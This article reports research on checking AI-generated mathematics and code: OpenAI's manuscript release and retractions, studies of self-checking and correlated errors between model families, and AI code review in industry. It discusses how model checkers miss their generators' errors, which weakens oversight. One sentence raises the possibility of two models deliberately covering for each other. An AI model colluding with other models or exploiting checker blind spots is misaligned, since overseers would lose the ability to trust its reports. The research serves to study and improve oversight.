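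A proof assistant could have confirmed the theorem, but it would not have supplied the list of earlier ideas, the explicit value of δ or the verdict on what the proof teaches. Those came from people who had understood the argument. Scientific American notes that OpenAI had solicited the companion paper, so the review was not entirely independent, but nine mathematicians put their names to it.

### The 722 manuscripts

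It is hard to give hundreds of results such attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model about 372 mathematical problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most of the published results came from one fixed procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time per result.

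About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain faults. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group had not endorsed the findings. So for more than half of the results, outside checking largely began after publication.

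OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, changing proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

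Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. If the company did catch the error, that would be evidence that its own checks work, though late.

A complete formal proof would have exposed this kind of mistake. The proof assistant's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign or a proof that needs a hypothesis missing from the statement. It also records which results depend on which, whereas readers of prose manuscripts have to trace for themselves how far an error spreads.

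Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results will prove correct or repairable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how often the procedure fails.

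A reader could ask another model to check the unformalized proofs. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol, which called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone doesn't show whether the proof or the reviewer is wrong. If somebody doubts a Lean proof, anyone with a copy can rerun the kernel to check it, then debate whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

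OpenAI took a different approach to its next results, announced on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists agreed to coordinate the checking and asked OpenAI to publish both the text and the Lean version at once. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, so they are unusually well placed to judge whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis.

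The company withheld a third result, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, has sound mathematical foundations. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, mathematicians outside the committee cannot check the argument or any formal version of it.

### Correct proofs that explain little

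A long formal proof in Lean spells out many steps that a mathematician would take for granted, and nothing marks the few that contain the idea. Yet the argument for weaker checkers implies that such a proof should be exceptionally clear, because Lean's kernel never fills a gap and is in that sense the weakest checker of all.

That argument seems to have a limit, because a checker's weakness makes a text easier for people only if people have similar weaknesses. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the checker was a small language model, and solutions written for it also suited human readers. By contrast, the kernel can easily check ten thousand trivial steps in a row and doesn't need a sentence explaining where the proof is going.

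A written version can supply such sentences, but a reward for passing the kernel does not improve that version. Gamburd contrasts the 166 pages of the Navier–Stokes paper, which are readable in principle, with the formal certificate. He cites the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who thinks the machines' write-ups are badly written but not unreadable.

Reactions to the October manuscripts were also mixed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other authors better. The Information Age article describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

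These are individual impressions, and mathematicians write obscure papers too. But the impressions show why producing a Lean proof is different from writing a readable paper. OpenAI edited at least one manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, for readability. It says future releases should explain the results better and describe how the proofs depend on one another.

### Tests and proofs for programs

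Programmers face the same choice between trying examples and proving a general claim. This short Python program finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers by Euclid's algorithm:

```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b != 0:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

`a % b` is the remainder of a divided by b. Starting from 212 and 159, the program moves to 159 and 53, then to 53 and 0, and returns 53.

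A test runs the program on one pair and compares the result with the right answer. For numbers up to 10,000 there are 100 million ordered pairs, and a computer could try them all. For numbers of 64 binary digits, a common size in software, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take around 10²² years. So a test suite can only try a sample of these pairs, and as with the bitonic sorter, the sample may miss the cases where the program fails.

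A proof covers every pair at once, and for this program it is short:

1. Each pass through the loop replaces a with b, and b with a minus some multiple of b. Any number that divides the old pair also divides the new pair, and the other way round, so the common divisors never change.
2. The remainder is always smaller than b and never negative, so b keeps shrinking until it reaches zero.
3. At that point the common divisors are simply the divisors of a, and the largest of these is a itself.

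In formal verification, a programmer writes a proof that a program meets its specification, in a language that a proof assistant can check. The result holds even for inputs nobody has thought to try.

Tests are also weaker when the same author writes both the tests and the program. Suppose a model misreads "greatest common divisor" as "greatest common prime factor". If the task's example uses 212 and 159, it would not expose the mistake, because both readings give 53. For 12 and 18, the correct answer is 6, but the model's program returns 3 and passes because the model's own test also checks for 3. More tests from the same model would repeat the misreading.

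A test can also reject a correct program. Suppose the task is to find Bézout coefficients for 212 and 159, and the test expects 1 and −1. A program that returns −2 and 3 fails, although −2 × 212 + 3 × 159 is also 53. The test is at fault because it accepts only one of many correct answers. A developer who uses it to score or train a model penalises the model for a valid solution. A better test would check the property itself, by multiplying each number by its coefficient and checking that the products add up to 53.

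That amounts to using Amit and colleagues' verification program inside ordinary software. The program returns its coefficients with each answer, and a few lines of separate code check them every time it runs. This would catch the misreading above, because no multiples of 12 and 18 add up to 3. The check prevents a wrong answer from passing unnoticed, though it doesn't guarantee that the program will succeed on the next input. For many tasks, such as finding the shortest route or the right medical dose, it is much harder to design a certificate that is quick to check.

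Formal verification avoids the limits of sampling, but it still depends on a correct specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. A model that misread the task could write its misreading into the specification as easily as into a test, and a valid proof would then show only that the program meets the wrong specification.

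A proof may also assume more than the real computer provides. Euclid's algorithm is correct for whole numbers of any size, but a program in another language may store numbers in a fixed number of digits and give wrong results when a calculation exceeds them. A proof about whole numbers of any size would not cover these errors, and most such proofs don't cover running time or memory use either.

Neither proofs nor tests encourage a model to write readable code. A program that passes its tests earns the same score whether it has clear functions or tangled nested loops, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. A formally verified program can be just as hard to read. Its users may not mind, but a programmer who has to add a feature must understand the code well enough to change it, and then repair the proof.

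For much everyday software, nobody could write a complete specification. A developer can state formally that one customer of an online shop must never see another customer's orders, and may be able to prove that the software meets this requirement. But people still have to use the shop's pages to judge whether they are clear to a first-time visitor.

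## Do a generator and its checker make the same mistakes?

When nobody can write a complete specification, the checker has to be a person or a model, and for large amounts of AI output it will usually be a model. A developer can ask the generator to check itself or use a second model. The second model is worth using only if it rejects wrong answers that the generator would have accepted. If the generator misreads the Shawna problem and answers 75, a checker that misreads it the same way will approve the answer, even if a different developer built it.

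### What a checker can add

Lu and colleagues measure the value of a checker by its verifier gain. This is the share of accepted answers that are correct (the checker's precision) minus the share of all the generator's answers that are correct. If the generator is right with probability a, and the checker accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, then

precision = (a × t) / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

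gain = precision − a

The false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. If a generator gets 60 of 100 answers right, a checker that accepts 90% of those will accept 54 correct answers. The table shows what happens as the checker accepts more of the 40 wrong answers.

| False positive rate | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 54 of 66, or about 82% | 22 points |
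| 70% | 28 | 54 of 82, or about 66% | 6 points |
| 90% | 36 | 54 of 90, or 60% | 0 points |

In the last row, the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its approval doesn't help tell them apart. A checker's accuracy can hide this. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a checker that accepts everything also gives the right verdict 95% of the time, even though it catches no errors.

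The gain is an estimate of how much accuracy would improve if a developer asked the generator for new answers until the checker accepted one. Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairings of generator and checker, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The gain they had calculated predicted the real improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. The estimate assumes that the generator sometimes solves the problem. If it never does, further attempts only give the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

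A checker's false positive rate is an average, so it doesn't show whether the same wrong answers pass every time. Suppose a checker accepts 30% of wrong answers, and a developer runs it three times and keeps only the answers that pass every time. If each wrong answer has an independent 30% chance of passing each run, only 2.7% survive. If instead 30% of the wrong answers always pass and the others never do, 30% survive, and more runs will not help.

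*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) covers the range between these extremes. It gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing one check, so the share that survives k checks is the average of αᵏ. As k grows, that average depends almost entirely on answers with α close to 1, which are errors that the generator tends to make and the checker almost always misses. The same applies to a group of different checkers that miss the same errors. A developer therefore has to measure the checker's false positive rate on the generator's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at finding planted mistakes and still miss the generator's.

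*Hard2Verify* collects AI-written olympiad solutions that experts graded step by step, and it tests whether repeated checks help. The small model gpt-oss-20B quickly judged each step up to 16 times, and the researchers took a majority vote, which was hardly better than a single judgement. When the model instead reasoned for longer, its score rose from 59.7 to 70.9 on a scale that rewards recognising both correct and wrong steps. The researchers suspect that many quick judgements can't replace a careful one. Voting would also fail to help if the quick judgements tended to make the same mistakes.

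### Checking within and across model families

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines. Their nine benchmarks include Sudoku, competition mathematics, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each checker received a problem and an answer, reasoned in writing, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers grouped the verdicts by whether the answer came from the checker itself, another model in its family or a model from a different family. They counted the versions of a model before and after its final training as different families, because the two often behave very differently.

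Their main comparison uses the 21 models that had completed this training. On average, self-checking gave the smallest gains, checking within a model family gave slightly larger ones, and checking across families gave the largest. The models that were best at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own families than weaker models did, but slightly fewer from other families. The strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from self-checking. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did gain from it, which may explain why Song and colleagues, who studied older models, found that the benefit of self-checking grew with training compute.

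To test whether similarity explains the pattern, Lu and colleagues compared solutions from 12 of the models. A separate program turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the checker accepted, both in the 24 pairings within families and in the 108 across them. Across families, the gain also fell significantly as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The analysis leaves out self-verification because each model supplies only one such pairing.

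We can't tell from this measure which kind of similarity matters. Two solutions may resemble each other because they use the same phrases, follow the same method or reach the same number.

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers, so the gain from self-verification shrank, even though they rejected fewer correct ones. Both, especially Qwen3, got better at checking answers from other model families. These effects may be specific to this kind of training, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both went through reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and the researchers had no suitable pairs of models from other companies.

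Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models already check themselves while they solve a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected every error it can find, checking its work again will catch little. These phrases don't prove that any real checking took place, but the explanation is plausible, and it doesn't assume that reasoning training makes a model trust its own work too much. It is also a reason to use a different model as the checker, since that model may catch errors the first one missed.

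Part of the pattern may come from how verifier gain is calculated. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, checking raises precision to about 82%, a gain of 22 points. If the generator is right 90% of the time, precision rises to about 96%, but the gain is only 6 points because there were few errors to remove. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, while its cross-family score averages over many generators, some of them far weaker. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of checking a different family with the effect of checking weaker generators. A stricter test would keep the answers fixed and change only the checker.

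Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on specialist or general knowledge, in line with Song and colleagues' results on trivia. Freivalds' algorithm is a well-known shortcut for checking the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers), although Lu and colleagues list this among the tasks that offer a checker no shortcut. To check whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random column of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. Repeating the test a few times makes an undetected error very unlikely, but a checker benefits only if it knows the method and uses it.

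### Why stronger generators are harder to check

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Variation in Verification* that how hard an error is to catch depends heavily on which model made it. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both generator and checker, on about 4,400 problems with known answers. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems where every generator had made at least one mistake.

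In mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak generator, and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In the example with 60 correct answers out of 100, that rise in the false positive rate would cut the gain from about 21 points to 2. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so similarities between them may have contributed to the rise. But nearly all the checkers tended to accept a larger share of wrong answers from stronger generators, in mathematics, in knowledge questions and in reasoning about short texts.

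Zhou and colleagues looked at the solutions to find out why. Weak generators often contradict themselves or make slips visible on the surface. Strong generators are more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. Another model graded a large sample for surface errors and found fewer as the generators became stronger. For example, of the two wrong answers to the Shawna problem, 36 came from a visible slip and 75 came from a misreading.

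On harder problems, the checkers rejected more correct answers, but their ability to detect errors changed little. They often solved the problem themselves and compared results. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. A checker that works this way is a second generator, so its verdict is independent only to the extent that it solves the problem differently from the first.

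More capable checkers did better overall. On hard mathematics problems, however, the average of their success rates at judging correct and wrong answers levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o helped little more than the small Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much, when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong. Good checking helped weak and middling generators most. On 181 fairly easy problems, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trailed the 27-billion version by 10.3 percentage points, but by only 2.5 after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

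*Hard2Verify* extends the comparison to stronger models and harder problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it was false, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. GPT-5 was the best of 29 checkers, with an average success rate of 86.5% on correct and wrong steps, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 56.0%. The weaker checkers failed by marking almost every step as correct. In one solution, Gemini proved an equation for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and a fairly capable open model approved the step without mentioning the gap.

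GPT-5 also found the errors in Gemini's solutions the hardest to detect, so Gemini's trouble with them need not be favouritism. All three checkers found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest. However, Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which hints that familiarity helped it recognise correct steps. A model may follow its own way of reasoning more readily, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

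All these checkers are from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. But generators have also become stronger, and Zhou and colleagues' results give no reason to expect that checkers will automatically improve faster than generators.

### Errors by an unnamed author

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate a model's bias towards its own errors from the difficulty of those errors. It studied six fairly small open models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ shows an abnormality. Each model answered the questions in five collections, then judged its own answers in a fresh context that included the image and the question. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, the model was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject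 a correct one.

General leniency among the checkers could explain those figures. So Jin and colleagues collected wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge all of them, using the same prompt and a fresh context, without revealing which model had written each answer. They then fitted a statistical model that accounts for some checkers being more lenient in general and some generators making errors that fool every checker. The remaining effect is a checker's extra tendency to accept an error because it made that error itself.

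All six models had this tendency. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when they had produced it themselves. If a checker would accept an error from another model half the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept the same error from itself about 70% of the time, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%.

In a further test, the models solved the problems again without seeing the earlier answer. When that answer had been wrong, the new attempt gave the same error or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. So the models usually made these errors on their own, rather than merely deferring to an answer they had been shown. This also makes style recognition a less likely explanation, especially since answers to such questions are usually short and show little style.

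Fresh looks at the image did not solve the problem, but asking a narrower question helped somewhat. In Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck procedure, the model first answers the question again and then identifies a visible detail that would distinguish its new answer from the old one. A fresh instance reports on that detail without seeing either answer, and a final instance decides which answer the report supports. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer. All the steps use the same weights, so a model's blind spots depend partly on what it is asked. This fits the success of DeepSeek's rubric and of VeriHarness, the system that sends a checker back to the source files.

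The failures matter when a system uses verdicts as feedback. In a five-round loop where the model revised its answers after each check, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and approved, depending on the collection. The loop corrected at most 5.9% of them.

The domain is narrow. Checking a medical image often means looking for the same faint shape again, whereas a Sudoku solution is easier to check than to find. Jin and colleagues found that wrong answers passed 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. The effect may therefore differ in size for mathematics or code, although the method would carry over.

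### Errors shared across developers

A checker from another company helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the generator's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

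| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them.

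Agreement was higher between models from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each model in the pair whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average. Choosing a checker from another company would therefore remove only part of the overlap, and choosing a more accurate one could restore some of it.

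Random choice is a weak baseline because question writers try to make the wrong options tempting, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to pick the most tempting one. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models seem to share errors. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong, and the better the models, the larger the share of their apparent errors these cases make up. That could explain part of the link with accuracy, though probably not differences between companies.

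Kim and colleagues also used one model, the judge, as the answer key for other models. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the errors it shared with them as correct. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. Some judges gave especially generous scores to models from their own company.

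In that exercise the judges did not read any solutions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others, without an answer key. They compared the verdicts with a measure of how similar the judge and the generator were, based on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Their measure is

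κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, then by chance both are right on 64% of the questions and both choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, for a total chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 74%, κ is about 0.25. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.

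Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct on 71% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on 67%, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the generator's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

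Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models with additional training to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues say they have established correlations, not causes. Nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

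Some newer evidence covers frontier models, but in less detail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable checkers, cites a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes, which is still better than one. By a standard formula, nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of r count as 9 / (1 + 8r) independent judges, which equals two when r is about 0.44.

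*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from having models from several families each solve a problem once, without seeing the candidate answers or one another's work, and choosing the most common answer. Across seven benchmarks, this method picked correct answers more often than a single checking model did, by up to 20 percentage points on AIME problems. A model that scored its own candidates achieved almost none of the possible improvement. Jain's result for self-selection on similar problems was better, so its success evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

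The form of the answers helps reconcile these results. When a question has only three wrong options, two models that both get it wrong will often pick the same one. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers scatter unless the models make the same specific mistake, and agreement is much better evidence that the answer is right. A jury of this kind needs short answers that software can compare, so it could not vote on a proof or a large program.

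*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts the faults that models reported in free-form reviews of AI outputs. Reviewers of the same model as the generator reported 1,480 faults, of which 374 (about 25%) were real. Reviewers of other models reported 2,759, of which 771 (about 28%) were real, a nearly identical share. The totals aren't comparable, partly because the same-model figures leave out 24 of the 60 sessions in one of the conditions. The other models labelled 50% of the real faults they found as major, compared with 32% for same-model reviewers. But they also labelled more of their false alarms as major, so they may just have graded more harshly.

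### Which models can judge which

A general ranking of models is a poor guide for a developer choosing an outside checker. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built collections of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, a constructed language with a strictly logical grammar. Experts recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed solutions. The researchers then asked models whether each solution was flawed and what the flaw was.

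OpenAI's o3 was the best overall. In US law, the Claude models were also strong, while o3-mini and GPT-4o could rarely explain the flaws that experts had identified. The order of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini flipped between programming and science. In Lojban, o3 was the only model to match the human experts. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest on several collections, so it is a suitable stand-in for a limited judge in experiments on supervising stronger models.

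Models that are equally good at recognising flawed solutions can differ in how well they locate the flaw. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at identifying where the flaw was. Shared verdicts can therefore exaggerate how similar two checkers are, since both may reject a solution, one because it found the error and the other because it objected to a valid step.

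The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the real problem in 40% of them, and the human experts in 26%. The experts disagreed with one another a good deal, so some of these cases may have no single right description. Another model graded all the answers, which could have favoured certain styles of explanation.

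Outside information also helped here. When the researchers gave o3 the correct solution to a science question alongside the flawed one, it agreed with them on the first error in 78.5% of cases. Without the correct solution, the best model agreed in 69.1%. A model may be able to find some errors that look like blind spots if it has something to compare against.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

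There are at least four reasons why a generator might accept an error that another checker would reject, and most of the studies above involve more than one:

- The generator and a similar checker learned from much of the same data, including the same mistakes.
- The model recognises its own style and finds it convincing.
- The other checker is simply more capable.
- The other checker works in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the mistake arose.

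The right remedy depends on which of these is the cause, and some remedies cost much more than others. If the cause is context, a new conversation with the same model is enough. If it is style, a developer could have another model reword the solution first. If it is a difference in capability, the developer needs a better model, perhaps a larger one from the same family. Only shared training is a strong reason to look for a checker from another company, and even that may not help much if every company trains on similar text.

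The existing evidence narrows the possible explanations a little. Jin and colleagues ran every check in a fresh context and still found that checkers strongly favoured their own errors, so a fresh context can't be a complete remedy. They hid the authors' names but left the wording unchanged, so the checkers could still have responded to style. Goel and colleagues measured similarity by multiple-choice answers, which have no style, and this similarity still predicted how generous the judges were. That points towards shared mistakes, although models that choose similar answers may also write in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues' results show how much the generator's ability matters. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the checker never became robust when it was the same size as the generator, but the two models were then similar in both ability and training, so that run can't separate the two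 effects.

One experiment could test all four causes. Researchers would collect wrong solutions to the same problems from several generators, ideally choosing pairs in which two generators had made the same mistake at the same step. If a model still accepted its own version more often than the other generator's, the difficulty of the error could not be the reason. The researchers would then change one condition at a time.

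| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Train two models on the same invented falsehood and a third, otherwise identical, model without it | Only the third rejects solutions that rely on the falsehood |
| Recognition of style | Have another model reword each solution but keep every step | The preference for one's own errors shrinks |
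| Difference in capability | Use checkers of several sizes with the same training data | Larger checkers accept fewer errors, whoever made them |
| Fresh context | Let the generator check with and without the original conversation | It accepts fewer errors without the conversation |

The condition on training data is the hardest to meet for real systems, because companies seldom publish what they train on and a model may have learned from another's outputs. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting a falsehood, much as Davidson and colleagues avoided it with their fictitious cures, but this would show only how a shared false fact spreads. A shared habit of reasoning, such as forgetting to consider zero as a special case, would be harder to plant and is probably closer to what goes wrong in a long proof.

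A model that rewords a flawed solution may repair it or make the flaw more obvious, so people would have to confirm that the error is still there and unchanged. The researchers would also have to record the false positive rate and the share of correct solutions accepted separately for each condition. Otherwise, a checker that had only become stricter with every solution would look less biased.

Such an experiment would measure unintentional mistakes, so a low rate of shared errors would not rule out two models deliberately covering for each other.

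Until someone runs it, a developer can still settle the practical question for a particular pair of models. The developer collects a few hundred of the generator's real errors on problems with known answers, mixes them with correct solutions, and gives the set to the generator in a fresh context and to each outside candidate. The developer then calculates the gain for each. The result will hold only for that kind of task, and the developer will need to repeat the test when either model changes.

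## Does a second model find more faults in AI-written code?

Software teams have to decide every day who or what should check their code, because models now write it faster than people can read it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In a separate, larger Anthropic codebase, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September.

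A programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, a set of edits with a description of their purpose. Colleagues review it, then someone merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which restores the old code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), review had become a bottleneck by March, and customers said many pull requests were skimmed instead of read closely.

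*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this bottleneck at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

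| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Most of the extra human effort went into approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

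Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. Counts of reverts and quick fixes miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

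At a company like this one, an AI reviews most changes, so the company only has to decide whether the reviewer should be the model that wrote the code.

### Early AI reviewers and their false alarms

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to criticize model-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead its users. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

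The critic belonged to the same family as the models behind ChatGPT, whose code it reviewed. Its success therefore supports training a model to criticise, but does not show whether the critic should come from another developer.

The internet company Cloudflare also had trouble with false alarms, according to its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). Its engineers first gave a model the edits and a general request to find bugs. The model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. The engineers now run up to seven AI reviewers, each with its own subject, such as security or performance. A coordinating model removes duplicates and judges how serious each finding is. The improvement they describe came from dividing up the work, which a developer can do with a single model.

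### GitHub's tests with two model families

In April 2026, GitHub introduced an experimental feature called Rubber Duck in its Copilot programming assistant. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to review the work of one of Anthropic's Claude models. The review takes place after Claude drafts a plan, after it writes complex code, and after it writes tests but before it runs them.

In one trial, Rubber Duck, GitHub Copilot CLI's cross-model review feature, found that three files were still reading a stored value that the new code no longer wrote. The mistake would have broken a website's email confirmation page without any error message. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks, adding Rubber Duck to the smaller Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of its performance gap with the stronger Claude Opus, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model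 review* (2026). On tasks that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet with Rubber Duck scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

The baseline was Sonnet working alone, so part of the gain may come from having any second review. A fresh instance of Sonnet might also have noticed the three files.

A later test dealt with this problem by holding the cost constant. It used ReviewBench, GitHub's collection of 219 pull requests from 187 public projects in 19 programming languages. To decide which faults a reviewer should find, GitHub gathered candidates from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed the results against a common rubric. The main measure is recall, the share of these known faults that a reviewer reports. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers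 to the test* (2026), GitHub included a smaller share of tiny changes than programmers make in practice, because review matters more for larger ones.

Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of known critical bugs with a budget of $3 per review. The best set-up with a single model caught 61.3%.

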